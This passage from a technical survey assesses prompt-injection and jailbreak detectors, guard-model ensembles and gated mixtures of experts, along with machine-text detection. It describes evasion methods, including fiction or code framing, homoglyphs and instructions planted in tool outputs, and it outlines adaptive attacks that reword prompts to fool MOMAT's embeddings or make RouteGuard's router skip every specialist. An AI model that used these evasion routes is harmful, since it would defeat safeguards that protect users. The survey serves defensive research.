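Testers measure robust accuracy on images under a limit on how much an attacker can change the pixels, but text has no equivalent limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the number of changed characters is a poor measure of an attack's size. Attackers are limited instead by the need for a prompt to produce a harmful answer or take control of an agent, and for a machine-written essay to stay readable.

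Attackers can't change a word by a small amount, so they can't apply PGD directly. They usually reword the text, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a novel or hiding it in computer code, and try again if that fails. Some change only the characters, as in a homoglyph attack, which replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

Most of the detectors for prompts are guard models, which are language models that screen a prompt, a document or a whole conversation before the main model acts on it. Some detect jailbreaks or prompt injection. Others flag any harmful request, disguised or not, so a high score for such a model does not necessarily show that it resists attack.

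### Why one detector is not enough

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen publicly available prompt-injection detectors. These detectors screen what an AI agent's software tools return, such as emails, calendar entries and database records, before the agent receives it.

To get realistic tool outputs, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled every output that changed as an attack. A third collection, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that six of the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

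| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every attack in AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo scores was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between the two agent collections, the correlation was only 0.28.

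Liu traced much of this to training data. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not on the attacks used in the test. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. This training did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Horizon-Labs had trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the attacks from the three tests in the five training sources searched.

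False alarm rates also varied widely. At their default thresholds, some detectors flagged no harmless tool outputs, while one flagged 93% of those in τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks because a task usually needs several outputs. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found similar problems on another mixture of unfamiliar data, where no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. It concluded that none could safely block prompts automatically.

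PIGuard is best on BIPIA and Horizon-Labs is best on the other two, a pattern that a gate could exploit. The gate might not need training, because the form of the input predicts the best detector and the agent's software already records whether a text came from an email or a database. An attacker can choose where to plant an instruction but can't change that record.

Liu tested a related idea with Sheltron, which accepts a label for the text's source. Labelling the text as a tool output, rather than "other", cut its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But when that rate was fixed at 1%, the correct label lowered its detection rate on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%. When a planted instruction asked for an unrelated, harmless task, PIGuard caught 93% of the attempts in BIPIA, but no other detector caught more than 39%.

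### One classifier for each attack type

If detectors work best on inputs that resemble their training data, developers could train one for each kind of attack. Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) built a simple early version called *MoJE*. Each detector, or expert, counts how often each word and punctuation mark occurs in a prompt, then uses logistic regression or boosted decision trees to turn the counts into a probability that the prompt is an attack.

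The four experts trained on the same harmless prompts, but each trained on a different set of attacks. The four sets were plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a password in an online game, requests with a computer-optimised suffix, and jailbreaks that people had shared online.

MoJE stands for "mixture of jailbreak experts", but it has no gate. It outputs the highest of the experts' probabilities if that is at least 0.5, and the average of the probabilities otherwise. An average of numbers below 0.5 is also below 0.5, so at that threshold the rule flags a prompt exactly when at least one expert does.

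On new prompts from the same collections, MoJE caught 90.4% of jailbreaks, and 96.6% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. A single set of boosted trees trained on all the data caught 88.0%, and 97.1% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Dividing detection by attack type therefore made little difference on familiar attacks.

MoJE caught 7%, 0% and 0% of the attacks in three collections it had not been trained on. Cornacchia and colleagues then trained an extra expert on each collection, which raised the figures to 94%, 60% and 47%. Developers can extend the system this way without retraining the existing experts, but only after they have examples of the new attack. Llama Guard, a guard model with about 7 billion parameters, caught 84%, 85% and 78% without additional training.

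*WAInjectBench* reports a more extreme case of narrow specialisation, in which a simple detector trained on one type of attack on web agents caught 90% of that type and none of any other. A gate over such specialists would have no suitable one to select when a new type of attack arrived.

### A gate over small experts

*MOMAT* adds a trained gate, and its experts compare each prompt with stored examples. It protects language models that developers have compressed to run on small devices, because compression can weaken safety training. Its developers used a language model to generate many harmful and harmless variants of a few seed prompts, then sorted them into M stores, which they call atlases. There can be two atlases, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts, or a separate atlas for each topic.

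A separate embedding model turns the prompt x into a list of 1,024 numbers, e(x), so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each store i, the system finds the k most similar examples and records their similarities, rᵢ. It then builds a longer list:

z(x) = [e(x); r₁, …, r_M; mean, maximum and minimum of each rᵢ; comparisons between stores]

Suppose the three nearest harmful examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the three nearest harmless ones have 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The means are 0.8 and 0.5, so the comparisons include a difference of 0.3 and a ratio of 1.6. Both suggest that the prompt is harmful.

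Each expert is a small network fⱼ that receives all of z(x) and outputs a log-odds score, fⱼ(z(x)). The gate receives only the embedding, from which it computes a raw number for each expert:

gⱼ(x) = aⱼ · e(x) + bⱼ

Softmax turns these numbers into weights, and the weighted sum of the scores is the log-odds that the prompt is harmful, as in the earlier three-detector example.

Training sets aⱼ and bⱼ, along with the experts' parameters. To prevent gate collapse, it also uses a balance penalty, which is zero when all K experts have the same average weight w̄ⱼ:

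penalty = (1/K) Σⱼ (w̄ⱼ − 1/K)²

No expert belongs to a particular store. They all receive the same numbers, so any specialisation has to emerge during training.

The tests used two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and Malicious Instruct. Without a defence, a compressed version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 32.5% and 28.0% of them, respectively, and a compressed version of Mistral to 68.2% and 67.5%. With MOMAT, all four figures fell to 0%. The models refused 12.7% to 17.0% of harmless questions on the same topics, the same rates as without it.

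These tests were too easy to show whether the gate helps. Three other defences also reached 0% on Llama 2, and the attacks were probably familiar because the test categories matched the topics of the stores. The paper also doesn't compare the gated experts with a single network or with a plain average of the same experts.

### Sending conversations to specialists

The best evidence for gating in this area comes from Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They first built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine older data sets, relabelled with 15 categories of violation. Three language models labelled every conversation, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. About 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one category.

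The RouteGuard system has five experts, which cover cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, social risks such as hate speech, and unsafe actions by AI agents. Each is a small guard model with 0.6 billion parameters that lists the violations it finds in its own area, or outputs "none".

The gate, which Mo and colleagues call a router, is another language model. It outputs the names of the relevant areas, such as agent safety and cybersecurity, or an empty set if it judges the conversation safe. If R(x) is the set it chooses and Eᵢ(x) is the list from expert i, the final answer is every violation on any of the chosen experts' lists:

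V(x) = ⋃ Eᵢ(x), for i in R(x)

This is a hard gate that can choose any number of experts, including none. It doesn't weight their outputs, so an alarm from one expert counts regardless of what the others output. But a conversation triggers an alarm only if the router sends it to an expert and that expert flags it. If the router sent 95% of unsafe conversations to the right expert, and that expert caught 95% of those, the system would catch only about 90%.

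Mo and colleagues trained RouteGuard and the single models on seven of the nine sources and kept the other two to test them on unfamiliar data. The table gives accuracy (%) at telling safe conversations from unsafe ones, and an F1 score (%) for naming the violations in the unsafe ones. 4B and 8B are the number of parameters, in billions, in the single model or in RouteGuard's router.

| System | Familiar sources, accuracy | Familiar sources, naming | Unfamiliar sources, accuracy | Unfamiliar sources, naming |
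|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.2 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0 | 71.8 | 81.5 | 23.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 | 46.4 |
| RouteGuard 4B | 89.2 | 71.9 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 89.2 | 72.2 | 87.1 | 53.0 |

RouteGuard outperforms the best single model mainly on unfamiliar sources, where it leads by more than two points in accuracy and almost seven in naming violations. On familiar sources, it is no better at telling safe from unsafe and leads by less than half a point in naming violations.

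The gain in accuracy comes from fewer false alarms rather than better detection. RouteGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 have almost the same F1 score for detecting unsafe conversations in the unfamiliar data (66.3% and 66.1%). Based on a calculation from those scores and the accuracies, RouteGuard caught about 14% fewer unsafe conversations than Llama Guard 3. Fewer false alarms are valuable in a chatbot, but a defence that has to stop attacks may need to catch more of them, even if it raises more false alarms.

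Mo and colleagues also tested whether the experts needed to specialise. They trained five experts on all 15 categories, changing only the random seed. To train a router for these experts, they tried every possible group of a given size on each conversation and used the group with the best combined answer as the label.

With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, picking two of these general experts gave a slightly higher average score across the categories than RouteGuard. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard did better, while the general experts gained little. This is probably because experts that differ only by chance give the router little to learn, but also make its mistakes less harmful. A good router can gain more from specialists, but if it picks the wrong one, it may miss an alarm that another would have raised.

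Router quality mattered a great deal. Four simpler routers, choosing among the same specialists, were between 71.3% and 80.1% accurate on familiar sources. RouteGuard with its smallest router reached 86.3%, below the 87.4% of a single Qwen3Guard of the same size.

The specialists were most useful for agent safety. When Mo and colleagues tested each specialist on its own area's categories, the agent-safety specialist scored 94.4%, compared with 80.6% for a single model of the same size trained on everything. For non-violent misconduct, the specialist scored about a point lower than the single model. Separate specialists may therefore help in only some areas.

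RouteGuard is also easy to extend. When Mo and colleagues added the five areas one at a time, they trained a new expert for each, left the earlier experts unchanged, and updated the router using 20% of the data from all areas. Single models trained on one area after another became worse at naming violations. The comparison may favour RouteGuard, because its router kept training on data from earlier areas while the single models apparently did not.

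### Fixed weights and votes

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested ungated combinations of detectors at GovTech in Singapore. The detectors were general-purpose language models acting as judges. They instructed each judge to ignore any fictional or academic framing, assess the underlying request, question its draft verdict, and then give a final verdict with a level of confidence. The system converted the final verdict and confidence into a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

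The test set contained 770 harmless messages to public-service chatbots, some of which were commands that looked like attacks, and 159 attacks written by another language model. Le, Goh and Tang combined the judges' scores with fixed weights. They chose the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times.

| Number of judges | Best F1 | Combinations that beat the best smaller group within them |
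|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | – |
| 2 | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

The best combination of three judges makes about six fewer mistakes than one judge across 929 prompts. That difference may slightly overstate the improvement, because the best of ten combinations will be ahead partly by luck.

Le and colleagues attribute the losses in larger groups to conflicting signals between judges. Overfitting is another possible cause. If the search could give an extra judge a weight of zero, adding it could never lower the score on the data used to choose the weights. A lower score on the remaining data would then mean the chosen weights fitted chance features of about 127 attacks. A trained gate has many more parameters and would need far more examples.

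As with the image detectors, variety among the judges mattered more than their individual quality. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weakest judge, to the best pair improved the result slightly, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash made it worse. GovTech chose Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite alone for live use in Singapore's public-service chatbots because it answers in about 1.5 seconds and is nearly as accurate as the slower judges.

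Votes did worse in *WAInjectBench*, which tested five text detectors and five image detectors on attacks against web agents. The table gives the share of attacks caught, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Rule | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7% (0.1%) | 38.1% (0.2%) |
| Any detector | 30.8% (1.7%) | 49.8% (13.8%) |
| Majority | 5.9% (0.0%) | 1.2% (0.0%) |

Two of the five text detectors caught no attacks, so a majority vote could catch an attack only if the other three all agreed. For text, the "any" rule caught only about three more attacks in a hundred than the best detector alone, because the other detectors mostly caught the same attacks. Their false alarms hardly overlapped, so the rule's false-alarm rate was almost the sum of the individual rates. False alarms also accumulate within a page. If the detectors flag 2.5% of harmless comments and a page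 has about seven comments, they will flag roughly 15% of harmless pages.

Changing the type of input added more variety than changing the text detector. The five text detectors together caught only 1.4% of the attacks that used fake pop-up windows, while GPT-4o caught 75% when given a screenshot of the page. Combining a text detector with an image detector would therefore catch attacks that all five text detectors miss.

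*GuardNet* (2026) describes an ensemble of small networks for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection, and its results support the emphasis on training data. The first version did well on familiar data but had an F1 of only 0.46 on unseen data. The best later ensemble reached about 0.92, and the paper attributes the largest gains mainly to changes in the training data and in how the models were combined.

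### Detecting machine-written text

Detecting machine-written text is a different problem, because the text itself may be harmless and the attacker wants it to pass as human work. In *Mixture of Detectors*, Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025) tested hard and soft gates on a harder version of this task, in which the detector must name the author as a human or one of four language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek.

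The experts in these mixtures are small layers on top of one language network. The network condenses the text into a list of numbers, which the gate and all the experts receive. The table compares the accuracy (%) of these mixtures with that of the same networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Network | No gate | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.6 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| DistilBERT | 92.6 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
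| RoBERTa | 91.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 87.7 | 91.2 |

Both gates lowered accuracy on every network. The best result, 94.6%, came from ModernBERT, a newer network, without a gate. In the two mixtures that Lekkala and colleagues examined, cutting the experts from six to three helped, and using only one helped more. The one-expert results are identical to those of the ordinary networks. Extra experts probably hurt accuracy because all the experts receive the same condensed text, so adding more brings more parameters to train but no new evidence.

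Lekkala and colleagues also altered their texts with synonyms, misspellings, homoglyphs (characters that look alike), swapped upper and lower case, and invisible spaces. An existing detector, Binoculars, caught 67.8% of the unaltered machine-written texts but only 0.65% of those in the altered collection. Networks trained on altered texts identified 87% to 90% of all texts correctly.

Their best defence raised this to about 94%. It makes a cleaned copy of each text, measures how much the copy differs from the original, and gives the network both the measurements and the original text. Feature squeezing is similar but compares the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. Lekkala and colleagues report no results for their gated mixtures on the altered texts, so the study doesn't show whether gating would help against these attacks.

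*DEER* (2025) reports better results with experts for different domains of writing. It compares a gate trained to choose experts by the text's domain with one trained by reinforcement learning, which was rewarded when the final verdict was correct. On five unfamiliar domains, the average F1 was 83.6% with domain matching and 85.8% with reinforcement learning. For the driving system described earlier, domain labels worked about as well as the ordinary training target. They may be less useful here because a text from an unfamiliar domain has no matching expert.

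Under three kinds of rewording, DEER's average F1 was about one point higher than that of the strongest competing detector. Rewording can be a severe test. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites earlier research in which a paraphrasing model reduced the accuracy of DetectGPT, a well-known detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%. But the rewording in the DEER test was generic and was not designed to evade DEER in particular.

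### What an adaptive attacker could do

Most of the tests on prompts used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, although some were new to it. Liu therefore describes the fifteen detectors' detection rates as upper limits.

*WAInjectBench* includes a small step towards an adaptive test. Its developers rewrote one set of attacks by hand, removing explicit instructions but keeping the attacks' purpose. The detection rate of PromptArmor, the best single text detector, fell from 70% to 36%. The rewriting required neither access to the detector's parameters nor an automated search. The test covered only this detector, not the combinations of detectors.

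*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacked a combination of six safeguards directly. The attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% predicted from the safeguards' separate failures. Testing the safeguards individually therefore underestimated the risk, as He and colleagues' work on images would suggest.

MOMAT and RouteGuard have weaknesses that an adaptive test should target. MOMAT uses a publicly available embedding model, so an attacker could try many rewordings of a harmful prompt in private and keep one whose embedding is close to a harmless prompt's. This rewording could change both the gate weights and the similarity scores.

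An attacker could concentrate on RouteGuard's router. If a reworded request makes the router output the empty set, none of the five specialists runs. A designer could run a lightweight general detector on every conversation that the router labels safe. The attacker would then have to fool a second model, but the detector would also add false alarms. Mo and colleagues tested neither the attack nor this precaution.

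## Can inspecting the experts show which signals drove a decision?

When RouteGuard flags a conversation, an analyst can see which of its five experts raised the alarm and which violation that expert listed. Most gated mixtures add up weighted scores instead, so several experts usually contribute to each alarm. The analyst can read each expert's score, its gate weight, and its contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the score.

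An analyst can also check whether the system would have decided differently without that expert by leaving it out, rescaling the other weights so that they add up to 1, and computing the probability again.

### Contributions and removals

The table shows this calculation for the three detectors from the earlier example, which together gave an image a 73% probability of being an attack.

| Detector | Score | Gate weight | Contribution | Attack probability without it |
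|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.51 | +1.01 | 48% |
| B | −1.0 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 81% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.31 | +0.15 | 77% |

Removing A reverses the decision at a threshold of either 50% or 70%, but removing B or C does not. The contributions also point to A as the main driver.

They disagree about C. Its contribution is positive, which suggests that it supported the alarm, but the attack probability is higher without it. If S is the combined score and S₋ᵢ the score without detector i, then

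S₋ᵢ − S = wᵢ (S − sᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ)

A detector's contribution measures its score relative to zero, while the effect of removing it depends on its score relative to the combined score. C's score of 0.5 is above zero but below the combined score of 0.98, so C lowered the average. The formula also shows that the weight alone isn't enough, because removing a detector whose score equals the combined score changes nothing, even if it has most of the weight.

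Another way to remove a detector is to set its contribution to zero and leave the other weights alone. This treats the detector as present but reporting a 50% chance of attack, which is log-odds of 0. Removing C this way lowers the attack probability to just under 70%, whereas rescaling raises it to 77%, so with a threshold of 70% only rescaling keeps the alarm. Rescaling is the better choice if the analyst wants to know what result the other detectors would have given by themselves.

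Both methods assume that the gate would treat the remaining detectors as before. In the speech system by Negroni and colleagues, each expert's weight also depends on what the other two extracted from the recording. Removing an expert there changes the gate's input, so an exact answer would require a gate trained for the remaining two.

### What a faithful reading requires

An expert's contribution is informative only if the analyst knows what the expert measures. If A is the Mahalanobis detector, a large contribution means that the classifier's activations were far from those of normal images. If A uses feature squeezing, it means that the classifier's output changed when the detector simplified the image. An analyst can check either statement. In *Divided We Fall*, four of the nine experts had the same PGD training and differ only by chance, so an analyst learns almost nothing about the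 image from knowing which of the four contributed most.

An expert's name usually describes its training data, which may have little to do with the input. A large weight on an expert trained on PGD images doesn't show that the attacker used PGD. In MoRE, the gate probably often failed to favour the fog expert on foggy images, so its weights would have been a poor guide to what was wrong with the images.

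The scores also need a common scale with a meaningful zero. If detectors output attack scores between 0 and 1, no contribution can be negative. A detector with a score of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 contributes +0.01, which looks like weak support for an alarm, even though a score of 0.1 suggests a harmless image.

Log-odds solve this only if the detectors are well calibrated. Suppose detector A gives harmless images an average score of 1.8. A score of 2.0 is then unremarkable, and most of its contribution of 1.01 comes from the detector's usual score rather than anything unusual in the image. One remedy is to subtract each detector's average score on harmless inputs, bᵢ, and report wᵢ(sᵢ − bᵢ), which is 0.10 for A.

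Contributions fully explain the decision only if the system adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. *VoteAlign* averages three scores, but a separate classifier can cancel the alarm, so the three contributions can be high even when the system lets the image through. In the multi-gate malware mixture, another network processes the weighted features before the decision, so no set of contributions adds up to the result. An analyst can still remove an expert and rerun the rest of the system.

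Joint training can make each expert's score meaningless even when the combined score is accurate. Under the error rule that Jacobs and colleagues replaced in 1991, each expert learns to cancel the errors of the others. Two experts with equal weights might score an image at 6 and −4. The average of 1 could be right, but neither score would make sense on its own. Training the experts separately and then freezing them avoids this problem.

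RouteGuard meets these conditions simply. Removing an expert removes exactly the violations that only that expert listed, so the analyst needs no calculation. But this shows only which rule an expert applied, not which words in the conversation led to the alarm. And if the router sends the conversation to no expert, the analyst has nothing to inspect.

### How the numbers can mislead

A large gate weight can belong to an expert that contributed little to an alarm. Suppose one detector has a weight of 0.7 and a score of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 3.0. The combined score is 0.97, which gives an attack probability of 73%. The first detector supplies only 0.07 of that score and the second supplies 0.90. A display that showed only gate weights would make the first detector look responsible for the alarm. The first detector lowered the attack probability, which would have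 been 95% with the second detector alone.

Duplicate experts cause the opposite error, because each one can look unimportant. Suppose two nearly identical detectors each give a score of 2.0 with a weight of 0.4, and a third gives −1.0 with a weight of 0.2. The attack probability is 80%. Removing either duplicate lowers it only to 73%, which is still above an alarm threshold of 70%. Removing both lowers it to 27%.

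The analyst can find such cases by removing experts in groups. This takes little computation because the detectors have already produced their scores, so only the weighted sum has to be recalculated. Three detectors give three pairs to try. Twelve scores, as in ENAD, give 66 pairs and about 4,000 groups of all sizes. A computer can still check all of these quickly, but deciding which groups to show a person is harder.

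Weights are also misleading when they multiply internal activations of different sizes. If one expert's activations are nine times as large as another's, a weight of 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second gives them equal influence. In MalMoE, Tan and colleagues therefore concluded that the weights "lose their practical meaning", which was one of their reasons for choosing a hard gate.

They measure how explainable the system is by how often the gate picks the better expert. The hard gate did so 95.3% of the time without drift, 80.2% when the number of flows drifted, and 78.2% when both kinds of drift occurred. The explanation is therefore least reliable when traffic is unusual, which is when an analyst would most need it.

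Gate collapse makes the explanation uninformative, though not wrong. If the gate gives one expert 99% of the weight on every input, that expert will contribute most to nearly every decision. The analyst can then learn which expert the system uses, but not why one input differs from another.

### What experts come to specialise in

Experts can develop recognisable specialities without anyone assigning them. In *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022) replaced one block of a ResNet-18 with four experts and a gate that used two of them per image. They trained the network on CIFAR-100 and checked for which classes each expert received the most weight. Classes of flowers were repeatedly grouped together, as were those of marine animals, trees and furniture.

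In one network, the five classes with the largest weights on one expert were chairs, cockroaches, telephones, lamps and bottles. Another expert's top classes were poppies, oranges, roses, tulips and sunflowers. Cockroaches and oranges don't fit the names an analyst might give these experts, such as "household" and "flower". Shared colours or plain backgrounds might explain the groups better. When the experts were in the network's first block, the gate did divide images mainly by their dominant colours.

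Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues tested whether the weights reflected ability. They sent all the test images through one expert at a time, then compared each expert's accuracy on each class with the average weight it received for that class. The correlation was 0.87 in a network trained with a penalty for unequal use of the experts, but only 0.58 in one that switched off overused experts for a whole batch during training. The experts in the second network were less specialised, so it mattered less which one the gate chose.

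The network with more readable weights was also slightly less accurate, at 71.95% compared with 73.10%. Training probably accounts for some of the correlation between weight and accuracy. An expert that receives few flowers during training has little chance to become good at them, so low weight can cause low accuracy as well as reflect it.

The images a gate sends to an expert may also differ from the images that expert responds to. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts and a gate that picked two for each image. They first looked at which images the gate sent to each expert. They then bypassed the gate, ran every image through every expert, and recorded which images produced the largest output.

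One expert seemed to specialise in deer when tested on the ten classes of the original image collection. On THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most to grainy textures, which the deer photographs happened to share. No expert showed a linear relationship between the gate's raw number and the size of the expert's output.

They also tried to predict both quantities from 66 properties that people use when judging objects to be similar, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". In a four-expert network, these properties explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the gate's raw numbers, but only 13% to 20% of the variation in the experts' outputs. The gate's behaviour was therefore much easier to describe in human terms than the experts', so an analyst who inspects only the gate will get a clearer explanation than the experts' behaviour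 justifies.

Across ten networks trained from different starting values, the experts repeatedly separated living from non-living things. However, a large output from an expert doesn't necessarily mean it had a large effect on the final decision, and these experts were layers in a network that had not been trained to classify or detect anything.

Experts with assigned specialities are easier to label, but they aren't necessarily more skilled. The table extends the earlier comparison by Mo and colleagues of RouteGuard's specialists with general models of the same size. It gives F1 scores (%) for naming the violations in each area, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

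| Area | Specialist, 0.6B | General, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | General, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, the agent-safety specialist still clearly outperforms the general model, but the general model does better than the specialist on social risks and about equally well on non-violent misconduct. Mo and colleagues conclude that the experts learned boundaries specific to their areas. These figures support that conclusion well for agent safety and less well elsewhere. An analyst would have good reason to take an alarm from the agent-safety expert more seriously than one from a general model, but not an alarm from the social-risks expert.

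### Do gate weights predict the effect of removing an expert?

Papers often treat an expert's average gate weight as a measure of its importance. *Cross-Architectural Mixture-of-Experts with Adaptive Soft Routing for Plant Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) combines three image classifiers and ranks their "global expert importance" this way. The averages are about 0.58 for Swin-Tiny, 0.29 for DenseNet-121 and 0.14 for EfficientNet-B0.

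EfficientNet-B0's average weight of 0.14 does not show how much accuracy depends on it. It had the largest weight on fewer than 9% of the images. Removing it could lower accuracy by almost nine points if it was the only classifier to get those images right, but might not lower accuracy at all if the other two also got them right.

The most direct test of this assumption is in *From Observation to Intervention* by Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026). They studied three language models with 60 or more experts per layer, where the gate uses four to eight experts for each token. They ranked the active experts by statistics such as how often the gate used each one and its average weight when active. Then they switched off the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts, one at a time, and compared how much each change hurt the prediction of the next token.

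Researchers tested four statistics at five layers in each of three models, using 200 tokens each time. The statistic did not reliably identify which expert mattered more in any of the 60 combinations. A security team that monitored average gate weights would be relying on this kind of statistic.

The gate weight on the token itself, which is closer to what an analyst would read for a single decision, did only slightly better. It predicted the effect of removing an expert at only one of the 15 layers tested, the last layer of OLMoE. The average difference in effect between removing the two experts there was 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, removing the expert with the larger weight would have had the larger effect on about 59% of tokens, compared with 50% by chance.

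Redundancy among the experts explains much of this result. In the layers they tested among the first ten of OLMoE's sixteen, Engmann and colleagues could switch off seven of the eight active experts and raise the average loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. When almost any expert can be removed with little harm, no measure can identify the important one. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% lower probability.

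Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, found that single experts can have large and predictable effects. Their small language model has eight layers with 1,024 experts each. Each expert responds to one pattern and adds one pattern to the output. Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled each expert by the words it makes more likely.

Blocking an expert labelled as handling time words made those words 34% less likely on suitable prompts, and blocking one labelled as handling places made place names 23% less likely. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "Moreover" changed the output by 0.4% or less. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this small effect to the gate rarely choosing those experts for the test prompts. A correct label shows what an expert can do, but the analyst still has to check whether the gate used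 it.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison also makes the effects of blocking an expert look more selective than the evidence shows. Blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect, but the model uses only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert would nearly always have been idle. Engmann and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing experts that were all active. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found most of their experts difficult to label, judging about 15% to have one clear meaning and about 65% to have several.

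No published study appears to have tested whether gate weights predict the effect of removing an expert from an attack detector. The results from language models don't transfer directly, because those experts are layers whose effects pass through many later layers. When the experts are a few complete detectors combined in a weighted sum, the removal calculation gives the exact effect without relying on the weights as a predictor, as long as the gate's raw numbers don't depend on the removed detector.

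### Gate weights as a sign of uncertainty

If a gate spreads its weight across many experts, one might expect the input to be unfamiliar and the decision unreliable. Gate entropy, which some balance penalties also use, measures this spread:

entropy = −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ

In the three-detector example it is 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10, which equal weights would give.

*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025) tested gate entropy on the traffic-scene mixtures described earlier. It compared images of city streets and highways with images of scenes absent from the training data. Gate entropy gave almost the same results on both, so it provided little warning that a scene was unfamiliar.

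Measures based on the experts' predictions worked better. On the unfamiliar scenes, the mixtures' uncertainty estimates were better calibrated than an ensemble's on all but one measure. The entropy of the mixture's combined prediction was the most consistent measure. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues also measured how far each expert's prediction was from the mixture's. This distance was poorly calibrated, but of their measures it matched uncertainty to errors best when they blurred or otherwise corrupted the images.

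*Don't Collapse Your Features* tested a simpler score, 1 minus the largest gate weight, in a mixture of five experts trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares it with 1 minus an ordinary network's highest class probability. The figures are AUROCs (%) for telling unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images.

| Unfamiliar images | Largest gate weight | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72.1 | 85.9 |
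| Unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 82.7 |
| Random noise | 74.9 | 91.4 |
| Average | 70.5 | 86.7 |

The gate did better than guessing but much worse than the ordinary network's confidence, which needs no mixture. The two columns come from separately trained networks, so the choice of score may not explain the whole gap. A closer comparison would use the mixture's class probabilities, which the paper doesn't report for this purpose.

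Softmax accounts for part of the weakness. It uses only the differences between the gate's raw numbers, so −9, −10 and −9.5 give the same weights as 1, 0 and 0.5. Even if every expert is unsuitable, the weights still add up to 1. Training also rewards the gate for choosing the expert that does best on familiar inputs, not for recognising inputs that none of them can handle.

Both tests used unfamiliar images, not deliberate attacks. An attacker who can change the gate's raw numbers can also concentrate the weight on one expert, which would make the gate look confident.

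### Explaining the gate's own choice

Contributions show that A supplied most of the score because its gate weight was 0.51, but not why the gate gave it that weight. The gate is another trained network, and in some designs it is as hard to interpret as the experts. MOMAT's gate is only a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the prompt's embedding, so an analyst could calculate how much each number added, but the individual numbers have no meaning that a person could read.

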